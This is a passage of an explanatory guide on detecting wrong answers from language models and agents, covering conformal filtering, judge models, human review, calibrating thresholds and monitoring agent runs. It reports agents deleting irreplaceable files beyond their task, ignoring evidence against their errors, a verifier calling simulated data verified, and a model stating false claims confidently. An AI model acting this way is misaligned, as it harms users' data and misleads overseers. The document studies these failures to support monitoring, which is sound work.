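3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If two true claims score 5 and 4, a false one scores 3 and another true one scores 2, the cut-off must be above 3, and the last true claim is lost too.
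4. Sort these cut-offs and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, as before.
5. In new answers, delete the claims that score below it and merge the rest.

A share of at least $1-\alpha$ of the filtered answers should then contain no false claims. On short biographies by GPT-4, the method raised this share from under a third to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, it raised the share from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims.

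The method needed only 50 labelled answers per dataset, but small calibration sets make the result less dependable. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the 50 answers in half, the share of answers without errors had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits.

Later tests found more serious limits. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) showed that filtered answers about obscure subjects were correct substantially less often than the average implied. Filtering to a strict target can also remove nearly everything. For a question about the shingles vaccine, filtering to a 90% guarantee deleted almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The paper proposes keeping most of the claims in each answer and reporting a calibrated probability, usually between 50% and 85%, that they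 are all true.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that an empty answer counts as free of errors, so a system can meet a strict target by returning nothing. The guarantee also failed when they calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and then applied it to claims by other models, most clearly in mathematics. Factuality again dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers were then empty.

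Deleting claims one by one can also leave a conclusion without the step that supports it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a version of this method for reasoning that preserves these dependencies, but it requires information about which claims depend on which. Another option is to make a doubtful claim vaguer, so that "opened in 1912" becomes "opened in the 1910s". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tested this on biographies. It also added a confidence threshold of 10, 50 or 90 to the prompts of two other methods, which made little difference to the trade-off between errors and coverage. An operator who wants to control that trade-off should therefore apply the threshold outside the model.

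### Three hundred answers without an error

The operator can check any threshold by reviewing a random sample of accepted answers. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate among accepted answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 right answers would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. In general, the upper limit is about $3/n$ for $n$ answers without an error, so a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 answers without an error. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

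In the example with a 5% base rate, 1.7% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so only about 1 in 200 samples of 300 unflagged answers would contain no errors. The sample has to be new, because the threshold would look better than it is if tested on the answers used to choose it.

### What can follow a flag

*GSAR* (2026) observes that methods for scoring how well an answer is supported usually return a number but no rule for acting on it. The operator has to choose a response for each kind of flag.

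| Response | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | Cases where a wrong answer is much worse than none | Withholds right answers (9,500 a day in the 5% example) |
| Retrieve documents and check support | Questions that reliable documents cover | Can't correct a wrong document |
| Pass to a stronger model | Questions too hard for the first model | Costs more and can replace right answers with wrong ones |
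| Send to a person | Costly errors that a person can check | Slow, and people miss errors |

Developers can also train a model to decline questions, but this usually gives only one level of coverage (the share of questions answered), while an operator can move an external threshold at any time. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the two approaches at the same coverage, because a model that declines more often will tend to make fewer errors even if it is poor at choosing which questions to decline.

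Passing flagged answers to a stronger model can help little when errors are rare. Suppose that model corrects 60% of the wrong answers it receives but replaces 3% of the right ones with wrong answers. If 5% of all answers are wrong, it corrects 2,100 and introduces 285 new errors. If 1% are wrong, it corrects 420 and introduces 297, a net gain of only 123 right answers for 10,600 extra calls. Sending a person only the answers on which the two models disagree would avoid most of the new errors, but it would miss cases where both models give the same wrong answer.

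A second model can also judge the first answer without writing a new one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 such judgments on compliance tasks. When the judges received an elaborate record of how the work was done, some raised more false alarms by rejecting correct work, but they didn't miss more errors.

### How well support checks work

Uncertainty signals have done poorly at finding unsupported answers, and models that compare the answer with the documents do considerably better. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes a check built by the monitoring company Datadog. A model lists every disagreement between the answer and the documents, quotes both, and marks each disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. An operator can then block contradictions but allow harmless unsupported claims.

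With GPT-4o as the judge, Datadog's check caught 83% of the unsupported answers in RAGTruth, and 79% of its flags were correct. Another prompt for the same model caught only 68%, but 91% of the flags were correct. Changing a judge's prompt can therefore have much the same effect as moving a threshold. If about 35% of the test answers were unsupported, Datadog's check wrongly flagged about 12% of the supported ones. At those rates, only about 27% of its flags would be correct on traffic with 5% errors, the same as for the signal in the opening example.

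A newer detector, in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), had an AUROC of 0.79 on RAGTruth with a general question and 0.88 with a question specifically about support. On a harder collection, its AUROC was about 0.76. Small models may need training for this task. One in *MARCH* (2026) averaged 55% accuracy as a judge before training and about 75% afterwards.

Small specialised models can be a good alternative to general-purpose ones. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained to detect entailment filtered claims about as well as a general-purpose model. They report that it used less than a hundredth of the computation, though their table of single runs implies about a thirtieth of what that general-purpose model used.

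### How well people catch errors

Human review is the usual last resort. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. But a fluent draft can persuade reviewers too.

PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians didn't adequately address the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct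 ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Review can also work well. *For the record* reports that it cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, although omissions remained hard to spot. A clinician who was at the appointment can often recognise a garbled note at once, which fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. A broader review of 106 experiments, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises, found that people with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better.

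An operator therefore has to measure how many of the flagged errors reviewers catch. If they catch 70% of the 3,500 flagged errors in the 5% example, they miss 1,050, in addition to the 1,500 that were never flagged. The final error rate is about 2.6%, instead of the 1.5% that perfect review would give. The operator can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in the queue, and use it as $h$ in the cost formula. Reviewers may also do better if they see the question and the source documents before the draft.

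Even careful reviewers disagree. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people agreed on 83% of 60 cases, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36, where 1 means full agreement. High-stakes or borderline cases may need a second reviewer and written rules.

### Combining signals

The simplest way to combine signals is to put them on the same scale and take a weighted average, with weights chosen using labelled answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) does this for two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0. The table gives the results for Gemini as F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted.

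| Question set | Best sampling signal | Best token-probability signal | Best model judge | Tuned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (trivia) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

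The combination beat the best single signal on only one of the six sets, but it was never far behind. Because the best single signal changed from set to set, the combination was mainly useful for avoiding a bad choice of signal. Logistic regression, a more standard method, did worse than most of the individual signals. Cherian and colleagues had more success filtering claims with a learned mix of four scores, which kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for one score alone.

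Combining signals helps little when they make the same mistakes. Suppose that $k$ signals are equally good, that their scores follow bell curves, and that any two have a correlation $\rho$ among right answers and also among wrong ones. Averaging them multiplies the distance between the right and wrong groups, measured in standard deviations, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

If each signal alone has an AUROC of 0.75, the average has:

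| Correlation | Two signals | Ten signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Two independent signals are slightly better than ten signals with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The model's learned errors affect token probability, self-reported confidence and agreement between samples, so a support check or a database lookup is more likely to add new information.

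An operator can also combine flags from different signals. Suppose two independent signals each have the detection and false-alarm rates of the opening example, and 5% of answers are wrong. Flagging an answer when either signal flags it catches 91% of the errors but produces 22,600 flags a day. Requiring both signals reduces this to 3,400 flags a day, 72% of them correct, but catches 49% of the errors. If the signals are correlated, the results under both rules are closer to those of a single signal.

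*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software package that tunes weights using questions with known answers. Unless the user supplies a way to grade the model's responses, the package has the same model grade them, which could build that model's mistakes into the weights.

### Keeping thresholds current

A threshold can go out of date without any visible fault, so the operator needs to audit random samples of unflagged answers regularly. In the 5% example, 300 audits a week would find about five errors, too few to show a change quickly. Four weeks of audits would find about 21. If the error rate among unflagged answers doubled, they would find about 41, a total that would almost never occur by chance if the rate had stayed the same. Drift charts can give an earlier warning, but the operator needs labelled answers to tell whether the error rate has changed.

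Some teams adjust the threshold automatically so that the same share of answers goes to review each day. This keeps the workload steady, but it can hide a rise in errors because the queue stays the same length while more wrong answers pass. This makes the audits even more important.

The operator needs a new threshold after every change to the model, prompt, retrieval system or sampling settings. Before release, the operator can run the new version on stored requests and repeat the labelling and the final test. If the threshold fails that test, Chatrath and colleagues don't adjust it on the same cases. The operator then has to label new cases, so it helps to keep some recent requests in reserve.

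## Monitoring agents that work in many steps

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web, running code or editing a file, then reads the result and chooses the next action. Its final report depends on every earlier step. If the model misreads a document in step 4 and reasons correctly from that mistake until step 30, the report can be wrong even though its tokens have high probabilities and the model states high confidence. An agent can also do harm before it reports anything, for example by deleting a file.

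### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent's task takes $n$ independent steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the task fails if any step fails. The chance of completing the task is $p^n$. For a 20-step task, this chance is 82% if each step is 99% reliable, and 36% if each step is 95% reliable. To complete the task 90% of the time, the agent would need about 99.5% reliability per step.

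Real agents depart from this formula because they correct some errors and build on others. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but 19% in computer use, where agents worked in a terminal. In the 20-step example at 95% reliability, 64% of runs contain an error. Recovering from 72% of those would raise success from 36% to 82%, while recovering from 19% would raise it to 48%.

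Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, but a failing test often exposed the problem anyway. When nothing visibly broke, agents noticed their first mistake in about one run in seven.

Errors also cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong, and the formula would predict that 37% of 20-step runs contain no error. The actual share would be 54%, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer runs. Hard tasks would also produce clusters, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) found that models err more when their own earlier errors are in the context. Larger models did this too, but reasoning before answering reduced the effect.

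The error rate can also rise during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. The formula therefore works best as a baseline, and operators should measure success on whole tasks.

Checking only the end of a run misses most of the evidence. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The exact counts are uncertain because a language model did the labelling and nobody checked its labels against human ones.

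### Questions with the evidence buried

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit by Luis M. Sánchez, tested agents on 41 financial questions about an invented collection of documents. In a typical question, the agent has to decide whether a fund may add to a position. To do so, it needs the fund's current value, the version of the fund's rules in force on a certain date, and the relevant clause. Six models answered each question three times under two conditions. In one, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it held the whole collection.

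| Model | Right, evidence alone | Right, evidence buried | Cost per right answer, alone | Cost per right answer, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 79% | $0.06 | $0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 78% | $0.12 | $0.82 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89% | 80% | $0.11 | $0.59 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87% | 74% | $0.17 | $0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 67% | $0.18 | $1.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 74% | $0.40 | $0.61 |

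GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence stayed near 98%, though only about 82% of its answers were right, while Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. When the evidence was buried, 89% of Fable 5's answers were right if it stated at least 90% confidence, compared with 62% if it stated less. Flagging answers below 90% confidence would have caught 14 of the 23 wrong answers for which Fable 5 stated a confidence level, but only 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26.

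Running out of search budget would have been a better warning sign for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a fifth of the buried cases, the model used up its search budget and the system made it answer. Only 44% of those answers were right, compared with 88% of the others, so flagging the forced answers would have caught 14 of the 26 errors. Hard questions probably use up the budget more often, but the signal is useful whatever the cause, and any operator who logs tool calls can collect it.

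The audit is small, and its grading has problems, which the paper discloses. The grader looked for the expected text inside the answer, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 grades from wrong to right. Two of the 41 questions were defective, and without them, burying the evidence clearly lowered accuracy for only two of the six models. Across all models, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a stated confidence had a confidence of 80% or more, but provisional regrading lowered this share to about 50%. Confident errors remained under every method of grading, but the gap between 98% and 82% may be partly due to grading errors.

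### How tools change stated confidence

The kind of tool also affects a model's confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave a small Qwen model either web search or a code interpreter. They compared the model without tools, the model prompted to use them, and a version trained to use them. The table gives the average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

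| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. The experiment didn't test this directly. The model was also far too confident when it used code, with confidence of 87% or more on answers that were all wrong. An operator should therefore calibrate confidence separately for search and coding tasks.

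Training can reduce the problem. The training reward gives a right answer with stated confidence $q$ a score of $1 + \beta_1(1-(1-q)^2)$ and a wrong one $-\beta_2 q^2$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive weights. A right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. For the small Qwen model on unfamiliar search questions, training with this reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.61 to 0.19 and raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76, with slightly better accuracy. The experiments used models of three to seven billion parameters, so the effects may differ in frontier agents.

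### Scoring the whole run

A monitor that has a confidence score for each step must combine the scores. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes three options: the last value, the average and the minimum. If 19 steps score 0.98 and an early one scores 0.40, the last value is 0.98, the average is 0.95 and the minimum is 0.40. Only the minimum reveals the doubtful step, but it would also flag a run in which the agent later corrected that step.

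In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of every step in a run. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how steady it is within a step, how the run begins and ends, and how long it is. A logistic model trained on labelled runs weights the features to estimate the chance of success. The table compares a version of this method that selects the most useful features with two simpler signals.

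| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, last step | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, last step | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The new method improves ranking moderately and calibration more, but it had an advantage because it learned from labelled runs and the two simpler signals did not. On HLE, where agents usually failed, learning to state a low confidence would by itself remove most of the calibration error.

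A calibrator also has to suit the task it is used on. One trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA itself. One trained on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro ranked runs on HLE as well as a calibrator trained on HLE, but its ECE there was 0.50. The problem was the scale of its scores, which new labels could correct. A calibrator trained on seven question sets reached an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.65 on GAIA, a test of general assistants that was not in its training data. All versions need token probabilities, which many current models don't return.

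### Dividing success into claims

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, need only the text of one finished run. Their method has four steps.

1. A model divides the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims that must all be true.
2. It links each small claim to steps in the run and marks whether they support it, undermine it or leave it unverified.
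3. A model estimates the probability of each small claim in a separate call.
4. The system multiplies the probabilities.

In one example, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The claims that it had created the case, set its status, linked a survey and notified the employee each scored between 0.93 and 0.96. Multiplying these scores by those for further claims about company policy and data integrity gave an overall confidence of 0.58, although the agent had succeeded.

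The table compares this method with simply asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, whether the agent had succeeded.

| Tasks | ECE, asked directly | ECE, graph | AUROC, asked directly | AUROC, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (long specialised tasks) | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

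With this model, the graph greatly improved calibration but not ranking. On runs by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54, close to chance. Part of the calibration gain probably comes from the multiplication, which lowers any overconfident score. Multiplying five scores of 0.95 gives 0.77, even if the scores contain no information. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the estimator, ranking improved on all three sets. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, for example, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.67.

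An estimate with the Qwen model cost 4 to 7 cents, while the runs themselves cost between 15 cents and about a dollar on average. The estimate also gives the reviewer a list of claims to inspect. In another successful run, the system rejected the agent's first attempt and the agent then corrected it, but the graph recorded only the rejection, and the overall confidence was 0.08. A reviewer who looked up the cited step could have found the correction and overruled the score.

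### Naming the detail to recheck

A low score doesn't indicate what an agent should do differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a response in 34 of the 95 failed runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none of these responses fully removed the error. The typical new plan changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested a more specific response with their Latent Critic, the adapter that names details a user never supplied. When it found a missing detail, the system blocked the tool call before it ran and sent the agent either a general error message or one that named the detail, such as the date.

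| Result on familiar tasks | No check | General message | Named detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed details that were correct | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Required details that the agent supplied correctly | 55% | 42% | 54% |
| Runs that succeeded | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| Recovery after a block | – | 24% | 37% |
| Correct calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |

The general message made the agent safer but less useful, because the agent often guessed again. Naming the detail recovered most of the lost work. Still, the agent failed to recover from most blocks, and on unfamiliar tasks only about 2% of runs succeeded, with or without the critic. A separate judge that reads only the text can send the same kind of message, such as "Ask the user for the travel date", which is more useful than "confidence 0.4".

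### Records that tie claims to sources

A source record lets a reviewer check the evidence for an answer, whereas a confidence score only estimates how likely the answer is to be right. For each claim, the record should identify the file and its version, the passage or table cell, and any calculation. If the claim comes from a tool, the record should contain the exact request and the result. The reviewer can then check that the source exists, was in force on the relevant date, and supports the claim.

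In one incident reported in the audit, Fable 5 was helping to prepare the paper and gave accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about the study, including one about the purpose of a script, all in the same tone. One confidence score for the whole reply would have applied to both the tables and the false claims, while a record for each claim would have shown which had no source. A single incident can't show how often such errors occur.

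Records take more work to use than scores. The system has to save the tool results and copies of any files that may later change, and the reviewer needs permission to open them. Software can check whether a quoted passage appears in the source, but a person or a second model sometimes has to check whether the answer follows from it. For 22 of the 41 audit questions, at least part of the expected answer did not appear word for word in the relevant documents, sometimes because it required a calculation or combined several passages.

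A complete record can still lead to a false conclusion:

- The source may be wrong or out of date.
- The passage may be genuine but not support the claim.
- The agent may cite one document and leave out another that contradicts it.
- A tool may report success after receiving a meaningless request. In some of the failed runs, agents passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool that then reported success.

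The software around the model should write the record, because the model can invent a citation as easily as a fact. That software needs checking too. In 25 of 58 runs in one public collection, a content filter stopped the agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

Scores and records work best together. The score can determine which runs a person reads first, and the record shows where to look.

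### Before an action that can't be undone

Success on the task is a poor sign that an agent acted safely. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as solved on the benchmark. A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

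Before a deletion, a payment or a message to a customer, these signals are worth computing:

| Signal | How to compute it | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Current state of the target | Read the file, account or record again | A false or outdated belief about what will change |
| Source of each value | Trace the recipient, amount and date to the request or a tool result | Invented details |
| Contrary evidence | Give a second model the saved tool results and ask what counts against the action | Warnings that the agent ignored |
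| Agreement between proposals | Sample the next action several times without running it | Arbitrary choices |
| Earlier trouble | Count rejected calls, repeated actions and exhausted budgets | A run that has gone off course |

The first two checks should come first because they compare the action with something outside the model. Repeated proposals start from the same history, so they can share an error from an earlier step. A low token probability or stated confidence is a good reason to stop, but a high one shouldn't override a warning from another check.

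A second model monitors an agent better when it is given a narrow question. When Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a whole run, the best found it in only 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A small model trained for the task did better, and using it to choose among several attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench from 82% to 90%. An operator can do the same by letting an agent make several attempts on disposable copies and applying only the best one.

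No score is precise enough to replace human approval for the most costly actions. If a wrong deletion costs $10,000 and a reliable review costs $2, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.02%. Showing that unreviewed deletions have a lower error rate than 0.02% would take about 15,000 of them without an error. Making the action reversible is easier, for example by moving files to a holding folder or saving a message as a draft. Where that isn't possible, a person should approve the action after seeing its exact target, the source of each value and any contrary evidence.
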